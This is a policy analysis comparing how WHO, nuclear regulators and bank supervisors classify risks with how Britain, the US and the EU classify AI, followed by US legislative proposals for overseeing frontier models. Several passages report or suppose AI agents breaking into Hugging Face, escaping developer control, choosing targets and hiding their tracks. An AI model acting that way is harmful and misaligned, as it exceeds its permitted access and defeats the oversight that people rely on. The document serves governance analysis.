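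A government may still prefer to keep quiet, because it could lose tourists and exports. WHO can therefore act on reports from other sources and ask the government to verify them. The government must begin doing so within 24 hours. If the government turns down an offer of help and the risk is large enough, WHO should tell other countries what it knows.

Most notified events never become emergencies. WHO's Director-General decides whether an event is a *public health emergency of international concern*, which means that it is extraordinary, endangers other countries through the spread of disease, and may need a coordinated response. The Director-General consults the affected government and a committee of outside experts, which should include at least one expert nominated by that government. If the government disagrees, the Director-General can overrule it after hearing the committee.

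A declaration obliges the Director-General to issue temporary recommendations, such as isolating patients or screening travellers. The Regulations define these as "non-binding advice". A country that goes further, for example by refusing entry to travellers, must give WHO its reasons within 48 hours and review the measure within three months, but WHO can only ask it to reconsider. The recommendations lapse after three months unless the Director-General extends them. The emergency ends when the Director-General, after similar consultations, finds that it no longer meets the definition.

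An Ebola epidemic in 2026 shows how quickly WHO can declare an emergency. WHO Africa reports that a laboratory in Kinshasa identified the Bundibugyo virus, a species of Ebola virus with no approved vaccine or treatment, on 15 May. Two days later the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an emergency. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) gives his reasons under each part of the definition of an emergency. The Democratic Republic of the Congo had only eight confirmed cases in the affected province, but 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths. Eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, which pointed to a much larger outbreak, and two travellers had already carried the virus to Uganda.

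The Director-General declared the emergency before convening the committee, which no Director-General had done before, according to WHO (2026). The committee met two days later and agreed with him. But the virus had been circulating for some time before anyone detected it, and the quick declaration could not make up for that delay.

Some consequences followed on a timetable. IPPS's *Day Zero* (2026), a statement by an international secretariat for pandemic preparedness, announced that the declaration had started the countdown for its "100 Days Mission", an effort to have tests, treatments and vaccines ready within 100 days. WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee on the epidemic of Ebola* (2026) records that the committee met again on 18 August, a few days before the recommendations of 22 May were due to lapse. An expiry date forces officials to review the evidence even when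 nobody asks them to.

### What went wrong in January 2020

The committee on the new coronavirus first met on 22 and 23 January 2020, when China had about 560 confirmed cases. Its members disagreed about whether to declare an emergency. According to WHO's statement on the meeting, several thought it was too early because of the "restrictive and binary nature" of the decision, and the committee asked WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert. Tedros declared the emergency on 30 January, when China had more than 7,700 confirmed cases.

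An independent panel that reviewed the response in 2021 concluded that Tedros could have made the declaration at least a week earlier. It also called February 2020 a lost month, because many governments waited even after the declaration. Some took strong measures only after 11 March, when he described the outbreak as a pandemic, a word that had no legal effect under the Regulations.

A yes-or-no alarm thus failed in two ways. Experts who were unsure could not issue a lesser warning, so they issued none. When WHO finally raised the alarm, it was the same one already in use for polio and for an Ebola outbreak in the Congo, and a health minister in Europe could not tell from the label that this emergency was likely to spread there.

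The 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations added a higher level, the *pandemic emergency*. *Introductory note to Int'l Health Regulations (2005)* (Burci, 2026) gives 19 September 2025 as the date they came into force. An infectious disease qualifies if it meets all four conditions. It must be spreading widely in several countries, or be at high risk of doing so. It must also be exceeding the capacity of their health systems and causing substantial social or economic disruption, or be at high risk of each. Finally, it must require rapid international action that involves whole governments and societies.

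Think Global Health links the new "pandemic emergency" level to the slow response to Covid-19. The new level should help with the problem of February 2020, since Tedros can now distinguish a regional danger from a global one, as he did when he said that the 2026 Ebola epidemic was not a pandemic emergency. It does less for the hesitation in January 2020, because the committee had asked for a level below the existing alarm and governments added one above it. The recommendations are still only advice at either level.

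### Nuclear accidents

The Soviet Union publicly admitted the Chernobyl explosion of 26 April 1986 only two days later, after a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Five months after the accident, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It applies when radioactive material escapes, or is likely to, and could cross a border in amounts that matter for another country's safety. The state where the accident happens must notify the countries at risk "forthwith", directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and supply the time, place and nature of the accident. It must also share data that help others protect themselves, such as the amount released and the weather.

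No one has to make a declaration first, which avoids the delay that a divided committee can cause. But the state that had the accident is left to judge whether its neighbours are in danger. Monitoring stations abroad provide a check on that judgement, because radiation is hard to hide once it has crossed a border.

Since 1990 officials have also rated accidents on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, which runs from 1 (an anomaly) to 7 (a major accident). Each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below, and only Chernobyl and Fukushima have reached level 7. The rating depends on the harm to people and the environment, the damage to barriers inside the plant, and how many layers of protection failed, so a near miss that releases no radioactive material can still reach level 3.

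The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale exists to inform the public, and the IAEA tells governments not to base emergency measures on it. Japanese regulators gave the Fukushima accident a provisional rating of 4 on 12 March 2011, the same day the government ordered everyone within 20 kilometres to leave. They raised the rating to 5 on 18 March and to 7 only on 12 April, once they had better estimates of the radioactive release. If the evacuation had depended on a correct rating, residents might have waited a month. The drawback is that a rating of 7 does not by itself oblige anyone to act.

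Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons let IAEA inspectors check that nobody is diverting nuclear material to weapons. Inspectors measure the material, compare it with the state's records and install cameras and seals. They plan their checks around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed for a first bomb, which for plutonium is 8 kilograms. If a state breaks the rules, the IAEA's board can report it to the UN Security Council, as it did with Iran in 2006. Power station safety is mainly a national responsibility, and the IAEA usually reviews it only by invitation.

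### Why nuclear war has no such alarm

A duty to notify would be useless against a nuclear attack because the attacker wants surprise, whereas a country that suffers a nuclear accident did not want it and usually needs help. An attacker's missiles could also land before an international official had consulted anyone.

False alarms are also far more dangerous in nuclear warning than in public health. If WHO declares an emergency over an outbreak that soon ends, some countries lose trade. In January 1995 Russian radar operators spotted a Norwegian research rocket and thought it might be an American missile. President Boris Yeltsin's aides brought him the case from which he could authorise a nuclear response. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the message had not reached the radar crews.

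Nuclear states have relied on deterrence, the threat to retaliate, and on treaties that limit weapons or prevent misunderstandings. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other at once about any accidental or unexplained incident that could lead to a nuclear detonation. In 1988 they agreed to give at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile tests. These agreements work because both sides want to avoid an accidental war, but they offer no protection from a leader who decides to start one. Treaties can also lapse. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026.

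The same division applies to AI. A company that loses control of a model has had an accident, and a duty to notify could work much as it does for reactors, provided someone outside the company can detect a failure to report. A state that uses AI to attack another would not report itself, just as a state attacking with missiles would not.

### How regulators designate important banks

After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators wanted to make the most important banks less likely to fail and easier to close if they did. The Basel Committee, which writes international standards for bank supervision, designed a test to identify these banks. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators, publishes the resulting list every November.

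The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* explains how supervisors score banks. The sample consists of the 75 largest banks, those already on the list and any that national supervisors add. The score combines thirteen indicators in five equally weighted categories: size, cross-border activity, connections with other financial institutions, complexity, and how hard it would be to replace the bank's services. For each indicator, supervisors divide the bank's amount by the sample's total and multiply by 10,000. A bank with 3 per cent of the sample's total exposures (roughly, loans, investments and other commitments) scores 300 for size.

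Suppose the same bank scores 300 for cross-border activity, 250 for connections, 250 for complexity and 900 for being hard to replace. The Committee caps the last score at 500 because it found in 2013 that this category affected the results more than intended. The final score is the average, (300 + 300 + 250 + 250 + 500) ÷ 5 = 320.

Any bank that scores at least 130 goes on the list. The higher its score, the more it must add to its *capital*, the money from shareholders and past profits that absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)* gives the scale:

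| Score | Extra capital, as a share of risk-weighted assets |
|---|---|
| 130–229 | 1.0% |
| 230–329 | 1.5% |
| 330–429 | 2.0% |
| 430–529 | 2.5% |
| 530–629 | 3.5% |

Risk-weighted assets are a bank's loans and investments, with the riskier ones counting for more. If the imagined bank has $1 trillion of them, its score of 320 means it must hold $15 billion of extra capital. Without the cap, it would have scored 400 and needed $20 billion. Listed banks must also issue debt that can absorb losses if they fail, help plan how they would be closed in an orderly way, and accept stricter supervision, as the FSB's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025) sets out.

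The Financial Stability Board's (FSB) 2026 list of global systemically important banks has 29 members, and only JPMorgan must hold an extra 2.5 per cent in capital. *Megjelent a világ legfontosabb bankjainak a névsora, mutatjuk a listát* (Portfolio, 2026) notes that regulators try to keep the highest category empty to discourage banks from growing into it. BNP Paribas's extra requirement rose from 1.5 to 2 per cent. The FSB cannot enforce the increase, so the French regulator notified the bank of it, according to *BNP Paribas maintenu sur la liste G-SIB de l'ACPR* (Boursorama, 2026). *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises* (Gandel, 2026) notes that the Federal Reserve sets the figure for American banks.

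Supervisors can override the score only in exceptional cases. The Basel Committee also anticipated that they might favour their own banks, so a home supervisor needs a stronger justification to seek a lower requirement for a bank than to seek a higher one.

The score measures how much damage a bank's failure would do, not how likely the failure is, and this is its most useful feature for AI. The Committee chose this deliberately, and supervisors may not consider likelihood when they override a score. Regulators can therefore agree that a bank belongs on the list while disagreeing about whether it is likely to fail. Experts' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe differ widely, so a government might do better to classify AI companies or models by the damage they could do than to wait for an agreed probability.

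The system also has weaknesses that would matter more for AI. It is slow. The extra capital that BNP Paribas must hold from January 2028 depends on data from the end of 2025, and an AI company can release several generations of models in that time. The score is also relative, so a bank that grew at the same pace as the sample would have kept the same score for size, even though the sample's total exposures grew by 69 per cent between the end of 2013 and the end of 2024. A similar test for AI would show which models were the most powerful but could miss that all of them had become dangerous.

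Designation does not guarantee safety either. Credit Suisse had been on the list since 2011 and met its capital requirements. In March 2023 its customers withdrew money so quickly that the Swiss government arranged a takeover by its rival UBS, with public guarantees, instead of following the plan for closing the bank. The extra capital may have limited the losses, but it did not stop customers from losing confidence.

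### The four parts of a working classification

The three systems have little in common except that each has criteria, a named decision-maker, consequences agreed in advance, and a way to revise or end the classification.

| | Outbreaks | Nuclear accidents | Important banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Four questions for reporting; a stricter definition for an emergency | A release that could matter to another country | A score of at least 130 |
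| Who decides | WHO's Director-General | The state where the accident happens | The FSB and national regulators |
| Consequences | Recommendations that countries may ignore | Immediate notification and sharing of data | Extra capital, closure plans and stricter supervision |
| Revision or end | Advice lapses after three months; the Director-General ends the emergency | The state updates its information and the rating | A new list every year |

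The 2023 statement on AI has none of these. Researchers have worked most on the criteria, but the other three may be harder to agree on. Governments accepted a strong Director-General partly because the resulting advice is not binding, and they would probably want more say over anyone who could halt a company's work. Bank regulators instead attached heavy costs to a formula that leaves officials little discretion. A system that combined a powerful official, broad criteria and binding consequences would be quicker than either, but much easier to abuse.

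Agreeing on the consequences beforehand also protects the decision-maker from pressure. A regulator who must invent a response during a crisis will hear from every company and ministry that would lose from it. When the French regulator raised BNP Paribas's capital requirement, the question of how much extra capital a given score should require had been settled years earlier.

### Classifying an event, an organisation or a technology

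WHO and the officials who rate nuclear accidents classify events. An event classification can be quick and temporary, and it would suit incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. Companies could report incidents using broad questions like WHO's, and an official could declare a few of them emergencies. But this kind of classification comes only after something has happened. That is tolerable for epidemics, which start small and take weeks to spread. Nobody knows whether a serious loss of control over AI would give as much warning, and a gradual loss of human influence might never produce an event to classify.

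Bank regulators classify organisations before anything has gone wrong, and some of their indicators would carry over to AI companies quite easily. A regulator could count a company's users and the other businesses that build on its models, and estimate how long hospitals or power companies would need to switch to a different supplier. These measures would help with the danger that many organisations depend on one faulty model. They would miss a small laboratory that had built a very dangerous model but had no customers, so the regulator would also have to assess what each company was able to build.

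Nuclear inspectors classify the material itself, so they treat eight kilograms of plutonium as a concern regardless of who owns it or what the owner intends. A government can classify AI models in a similar way, as the EU does with the most capable general-purpose ones. But a model's abilities are harder to measure than the weight of plutonium, because they depend on how testers question the model and which tools they give it, and its owner can improve it after the test. The classification is also harder to end, because inspectors can confirm that a state has given up its plutonium, but nobody can confirm that every copy of a published model is gone.

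"AI" as a whole would be too broad a category for any of these systems. WHO does not declare viruses an emergency, and the FSB does not put banking on its list, because nobody could tell from such a label whom to inspect or what to change. To give the 2023 statement practical effect, a government would have to identify particular models, companies and incidents. It would probably need all three kinds of classification, as it does for nuclear power, where the authorities license operators, account for fuel and report accidents.

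## How have governments classified AI so far?

Britain, the United States and the European Union have classified AI in very different ways. The British government lists it among the country's long-running problems, so officials must consider it, but nobody has to write an emergency plan for it. A 2022 American law led to one assessment of catastrophic risks that included AI, and the next is not due until 2033. The EU classifies individual AI models, and its classification is the only one of the three that puts legal duties on the companies that build them.

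### Britain: AI as a chronic risk

AI first appeared in Britain's National Risk Register in August 2023, according to Tech Monitor's *AI, cybersecurity and drone attack threats pinpointed* (2023). The government classifies risks as *acute* or *chronic*. An acute risk is a sudden event that may need an emergency response, such as a flood or terrorist attack. A chronic risk is a continuous problem that gradually weakens the economy, security or way of life, such as climate change or the spread of antibiotic-resistant infections. In the 2023 register, the government wrote that AI had implications "spanning chronic and acute risks" but described it alongside the chronic ones. Its examples of harm were more misinformation and, if Britain handled the technology badly, a less competitive economy.

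Officials added AI to the chronic risks just after removing those risks from the classified National Security Risk Assessment, the source of the public register, and before they had finished designing a separate process for them. The entry on AI therefore has no scenario or score. It mostly describes the government's plans, including a summit on AI safety and a central team to monitor the risks. Darren Jones, then an opposition MP, complained that the register "barely mentioned" AI and that ministers did not know what to do about it.

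In July 2025, the new process led to the UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, which covers 26 risks, from climate change to plant pests. Its four pages on AI focus on the most advanced models and cover biased decisions, fraud, disinformation, easier cyberattacks, job losses that shrink the tax base, and a possible arms race between countries. They do not mention loss of control, although officials say that AI could outpace safety measures.

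Officials gave none of the 26 risks a probability because, they argue, such problems are too systemic and lasting for that kind of assessment to work well. Instead, they reviewed the literature, held workshops about possible futures and mapped how the risks affect one another. This approach makes sense for job losses, which do not happen on a particular day. Because a biological attack would happen at a particular time, the analysis links AI to the register's separate entry for such attacks.

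### What acute status adds

The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) explains that every acute risk has an owner, usually the department that deals with the subject day to day. The owner writes a *reasonable worst-case scenario*, the worst plausible version of the event, excluding highly unlikely extremes. It then estimates the chance that this scenario will occur at least once in the next five years for accidents and natural hazards, or two years for deliberate attacks, because attackers can change their plans quickly. This chance is scored from 1 (below 0.2 per cent) to 5 (above 25 per cent).

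The owner also scores the harm in seven areas, including human welfare, essential services and the environment, and outside experts challenge the results. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience* says that departments and local resilience forums (groups of emergency services, councils and health services) then use the scenarios to write response plans and build the capacity to carry them out.

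In one scenario added in July 2026, an attacker gets into a water company's control systems and installs destructive software, so the company can no longer monitor or control its equipment. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* gives the likelihood as 5 to 25 per cent, with up to 200 deaths and a recovery that could take several months. With this detail, a local planner can start to work out how many people would need water, how many tankers that would take, and when it would be better to move people elsewhere.

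Organisations could not plan in this way from the AI entry in the *Chronic Risks Analysis*. The government suggests that they pick several chronic risks, either deliberately or at random, imagine how these might combine over 20 years or more, and choose three measures to work on. The exercise may be useful, but it is voluntary, and two neighbouring hospitals could prepare for entirely different futures. The analysis also includes examples of countermeasures, but these "may not represent current government policy".

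One firm consequence of chronic status is that the owners of acute risks must show how AI and other chronic risks contribute to theirs whenever officials update the register, according to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). The owner of a cyberattack scenario must therefore consider AI even though AI has no scenario of its own.

The two kinds of assessment are also updated at different rates. Beginning with the *National Risk Register 2025* (2025), the UK government has based the register on an assessment that officials revise continually. Officials describe the *Chronic Risks Analysis* as a snapshot and plan a new one before the end of the current Parliament, which could last until 2029. Its AI entry takes its figure for the growth of computing power from a 2023 review, which could be six years old by then.

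### A scenario for loss of control

In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, made no commitment. He said the government kept all the risks under review and already treated AI as a chronic risk. He added that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had its own AI risk register, which included loss-of-control scenarios. Feryal Clark, a minister in that department, had told Parliament in 2024 that this register dated from 2023 and helped the government track and reduce AI risks.

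Someone in government has therefore written such scenarios, but it is less clear whether anyone has a plan for them. Another MP asked how the government coordinated its preparations for a loss of control. Kanishka Narayan, also a minister in the science department, answered in March that the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, was studying whether models could evade human control, and that a fund of up to £27 million was supporting work on making AI systems do what people intend. He did not name a committee or department that would take charge in an emergency.

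The next register came out on 14 July 2026 and contains 95 risks, seven of them new. The Cabinet Office's announcement, *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register*, linked the new scenarios of cyberattacks on data infrastructure, water companies and police systems to the spread of more sophisticated AI. The link is fairly loose, because the guide to the register attributes the water scenario to reported attacks on the water industry, and the scenario would be the same if the attackers did not use AI. Darren Jones, the MP who had complained about the 2023 edition, presented the update to Parliament as a minister.

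Neither the announcement nor the guide mentions a scenario in which AI acts outside human control, and the guide still gives AI as an example of a chronic risk.

Officials could score a loss of control and say that they had little confidence in the score, although one reason for leaving it out is that nobody knows how to score it. The House of Lords Library calls both its likelihood and its impact uncertain. In the 2023 register, officials gave each score a confidence rating and drew lines on the charts to show the uncertainty. The register already includes "disease X", a pandemic caused by a pathogen that nobody has yet identified, with a likelihood of 5 to 25 per cent. For that score, unlike one for loss of control, officials have past pandemics to go on. A 2.5 per cent chance each year of a pandemic as large as Covid-19 comes to about 12 per cent over five years, which fits the official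 range.

They would also have to decide whether a loss of control was an accident or an attack. If AI agents break out of a test, no person has attacked anyone, but agents that choose targets and hide their tracks behave more like attackers than like a typical accident. The choice can change the score, because attacks are scored over two years and accidents over five. If the danger is constant, a 12 per cent chance over two years is equivalent to about 27 per cent over five, so the same risk would score 4 as an attack and 5 as an accident.

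A loss-of-control entry might describe something like the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, but on a larger scale and against hospitals or payment systems. It probably wouldn't cover human extinction, because owners leave out highly unlikely extremes. A hospital could still use the entry to find out how long it can manage without its computers.

Ministers have moved a little closer to planning for this. In October 2026 Narayan promised that Britain would be better prepared for serious incidents involving autonomous AI. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, objected that the announcement contained no new power, timetable or obligation on developers, ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that the world was at a "tipping point". He said the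 AI Security Institute believed, without being certain, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). If the government thinks this could happen within five years, it falls within the period the register covers, and it is hard to see why AI should remain only a chronic risk.

### The United States: a report every ten years

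The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 covers AI only under "emerging technologies". It mainly requires officials to produce an assessment and a plan.

For the assessment, the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA must consult people across the government, from the Joint Chiefs of Staff to the Geological Survey, and report to Congress. The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* lists what the report must contain. Experts must estimate the total likelihood and consequences of global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years. Officials must list the possible threats, including very unlikely ones, and forecast whether the risk will rise or fall over ten years. They must also propose better ways to assess it and, where appropriate, new laws.

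The first report was due by 23 December 2023. RAND's assessment appeared in 2024 and gave no probability for an AI catastrophe. The Act allows this, because it calls for separate estimates for each threat only "where reasonably feasible and credible", and officials must explain whatever limits their ability to assess a risk. Still, the assessment did not give legislators figures for comparing the danger from AI with that from nuclear war.

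The plan is an annex that officials must add to federal emergency plans, setting out how to look after civilians in a catastrophe. It has to cover basic needs, supplies of critical goods, public alerts when the threat is high, and what to do if several layers of critical infrastructure fail for a long time. Such a plan would help after an AI-run attack on the power grid, as it would after a solar storm, but it would not help anyone notice that a developer was losing control of a model.

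After the first report, the Act requires a new one only every ten years, so the next is due in December 2033. That interval is reasonable for supervolcanoes but far too long for AI. The 2024 assessment already predates the break-in at Hugging Face and the models that carried it out.

Since then, events have influenced federal AI policy more visibly than the assessment has. According to CSIS, a Washington think tank, the administration was mainly trying to remove regulation until April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model. Mythos could reportedly find thousands of software flaws without human help. The White House then considered reviewing the most capable models before their release, but settled for a voluntary arrangement in June.

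State legislators have gone further than Congress in attaching duties to a class of models. California and New York were first. Illinois has since approved SB 315, which also requires outside audits, a provision the other two states had dropped from their laws.

### "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". The order did not change the legal definition of AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026). It therefore did not move any model, company or risk into a different legal class, and the new term added no safety duties.

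The change shows up in official names. The federal centre that tests AI models began as the AI Safety Institute, later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The Associated Press puts its funding at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget.

The label may also confuse people, because researchers use "superintelligence" only for AI far more capable than humans. If "Super Intelligence" also covers spam filters, readers of a federal document can't tell from the term whether officials mean one of these or a system that might escape human control. Britain's "chronic" label has modest consequences, but it does distinguish some risks from others.

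### The European Union: classifying models

The EU's AI Act applies its systemic-risk label to general-purpose models that are at least as capable as the most advanced ones. Capabilities are hard to compare, so as a first test, the Act presumes that a model qualifies if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. Ten thousand chips that each complete 400 trillion useful operations a second would reach this threshold in about 29 days. California's threshold is ten times as high.

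The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can try to rebut the presumption by showing that the model's particular characteristics make it an exception that poses no systemic risk. It might show, for example, that the training run went badly and produced a model well behind the leaders. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in the class.

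The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. It considers the model's size, training data, test results, autonomy and access to tools, as well as how many people and businesses use it. This power matters because developers keep getting more ability out of the same amount of computing. It also lets the Commission designate a dangerous model from a small laboratory with few customers.

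Developers of models in this class must test them, including by trying to provoke unwanted behavior. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect their models against theft. A developer that publishes its model for anyone to download is exempt from some of the Act's ordinary paperwork, unless the model poses a systemic risk.

CSIS compared the EU code with six US state bills, the Seoul commitments and a proposal by Anthropic. All nine would have developers write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, and assess and reduce risks. They differ much more over which models and harms to cover, and the EU regime covers more of both than any of the state bills.

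These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the European market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models that were on the market before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply, so the Commission cannot yet enforce the duties for every model in use.

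The Act also lets a developer with new reasons ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, and the Commission can change the computing threshold without a new law. If it doesn't, more models will cross the threshold as training budgets grow, and the developers of weaker ones may argue that their models no longer match the most advanced. Accepting that argument would keep the class small, but a model that trails the leaders in 2028 could be more dangerous than the best model of 2025, and the list of important banks has the same weakness.

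The table compares the four classifications.

| | British chronic risk | US 2022 Act | "Super Intelligence" | EU systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | A continuous problem that erodes the economy, security or way of life | A threat that could seriously harm civilisation or critical infrastructure | The existing definition of AI | Capabilities that match the most advanced models |
| Who decides | Government officials, after consulting experts | Homeland Security and FEMA | The president | The Commission, often after the developer notifies it |
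| Consequences | Owners of acute risks must consider AI | A report to Congress and general emergency plans | New names | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security, with fines for failure |
| Revision | A new edition before the end of this Parliament | A new report every ten years | Another order | Reassessment on request; an adjustable threshold |

### One risk, or a cause of many?

A government can treat AI as a risk in its own right or as something that makes other risks worse. Britain takes the second approach in its risk register, which has the advantage of keeping departments in charge of emergencies they already understand. Burnham told MPs in November that attackers had used AI tools against the Department for Work and Pensions, which had to take some services offline. Staff have to restore those services in much the same way whether a person or a program wrote the malicious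 code.

The weakness is that each owner sees only a small part of the change. Suppose AI doubles the chance of each of ten kinds of attack, from 2 to 4 per cent. The register gives every likelihood between 1 and 5 per cent the same score, so none of the ten scores would change. Yet if the attacks are independent, the chance of at least one rises from 18 to 34 per cent. They may well not be, since the same model could help attackers target water companies, hospitals and the police in a single week. The response plans for all three might also rely on the same few specialists.

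Some harms also fit no other entry. For example, a model that has escaped its developer's control but has not yet damaged anything is neither a cyberattack nor a power cut. The gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe is even harder to place. The *Chronic Risks Analysis* connects AI with disinformation, inequality and the power of large technology companies, but each covers only part of the problem.

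Treating AI only as a single risk would have the opposite problem. One department would be responsible for everything from faked videos to engineered viruses, and a water company might never read the AI entry. A better approach would give loss of control its own acute scenario and owner, keep AI as a cause within the other entries, and make one team responsible for adding up AI's effects across them. The British government already has much of the material for this, because the science department's register contains loss-of-control scenarios and the owners of other risks must report how AI affects those risks.

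## What could governments do once AI is classified this way?

Listing loss of control in a risk register would show officials what to prepare for, but would not give them power over the companies that build AI. Governments also need ways to prevent the release of dangerous systems, detect problems early, respond to them and cooperate with one another. By early December 2026, American legislators had drafted many such measures, but few had become law.

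### Who checks a model, and who can block it?

Companies have promised the least under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed in September with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), the accord is voluntary and focuses on measures such as internal and external safety audits. The administration later set a 31 December deadline for hiring the external auditors, but missing it would not break any law.

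The FRONTIER bill of July 2026 relies on private verifiers licensed by the government. A developer would have to hire one if it had earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI over the previous three years. The verifier would have access to the company's unedited records and systems, and would report to the company and the government at least every six months. The verifier would judge whether the company's safeguards were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk.

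That test is a permissive way to decide how much risk to tolerate. A model that might cure many diseases could pass despite a considerable chance of causing mass deaths. British safety regulators, by contrast, do not normally let large benefits justify an intolerable risk.

The bill holds verifiers only partly accountable for real-world outcomes, though Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes this kind of verification, praised it for that accountability. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved proved unsafe, but the text introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives protects it from lawsuits over a catastrophe except for wilful misconduct. The bill also requires verifiers to show that they are independent of the AI industry, but it lets developers choose their verifier. Few developers are large enough to need one, so losing a single client could cost a verifier much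 of its income.

Representative Lori Trahan, who introduced the bill with Jay Obernolte, has since rewritten it. Hashim and colleagues compare her new version, which sets no binding federal safety standards, with two stricter proposals. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would do the assessments. The SAFE AI Act, a draft by two Democratic representatives and one Republican, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before any use, even internal. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties.

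Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published his own plan on 30 November. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s Not Enough* (2026) reports that he wants companies to assess risks before training a model, and independent evaluators to have "employee-like access". HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, objects that many likely evaluators have financial or personal ties to Anthropic. Strict conflict-of-interest rules or government testers could reduce this problem.

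| Proposal | Who decides | On what evidence | With what force |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The companies | Internal and external safety audits | None in law |
| FRONTIER | Private verifiers advise; the Commerce Secretary can halt a model | Company records, systems and safeguards | Fines for breaking the rules; a halt if catastrophe is imminent |
| MONITOR | The government, using independent assessments | Assessment before release | No release without approval |
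| SAFE AI | The Commerce Secretary | Tests by government evaluators against government standards | A block on release; liability for harm |
| Amodei's plan | The government | Risk assessments and independent tests | A block on training, internal use or release |

Approval at the point of release would miss accidents during a company's own tests, which is a strong reason to cover internal use too. Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposal goes further than any plan in the table. It would require AI companies worth $1 billion or more to get permission from Congress to operate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

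The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a requirement to pass an assessment is only as strong as the agency behind it. The federal testing centre has about $10 million a year. If five leading companies each released four major models a year, the centre would have about $500,000 for each assessment, even if it spent its whole budget on them. The Institute suggests that, with so few companies to cover, government testers could be faster and more independent than a new private testing industry.

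None of the congressional plans would take full effect soon. Most of the SAFE AI Act would start after 18 months. The July FRONTIER bill could take just as long, because it allows 180 days to write the licensing rules and then gives companies a year from the first licence to get a verifier. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their Senate majority at 56 to 44, short of the 67 votes needed to override a veto.

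### Limits on pace

Tests may not keep up if AI systems begin to design their own successors, a process called *recursive self-improvement*. Amodei therefore proposes that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using each powerful new model to help build the next one. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself, except for safety work, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

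If each model had to wait 90 days, there could be at most about four generations of models building models in a year, compared with 26 for a 14-day wait. But the rule would not limit how much each generation improved on the last, and a company could keep using its previous model during the wait.

The SAFE AI Act would let officials limit how fast capabilities grow or what developers put into building a model. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom's government has recommended a cap on the computing power that a company may devote to AI systems doing AI research, as Wiblin explains in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. Computing power is easier to measure than capabilities, since a cap on capabilities would depend on tests that can miss some of them. But developers keep learning to do more with the same amount of computing power, so a cap on it would need regular revision.

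Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to outlaw superintelligence, thinks slowing down is not enough. Others fear a slowdown would let rivals catch up. Amodei himself says American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A 90-day delay would use up a quarter to a half of that lead unless China slowed down too.

### Detecting trouble early

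Under SB 53, developers in California have had to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services since January 2026. They have 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's 72-hour deadline takes effect in January 2027. The July FRONTIER bill also allows 72 hours, counted from when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. Otherwise, a company could put off the deadline by prolonging its investigation.

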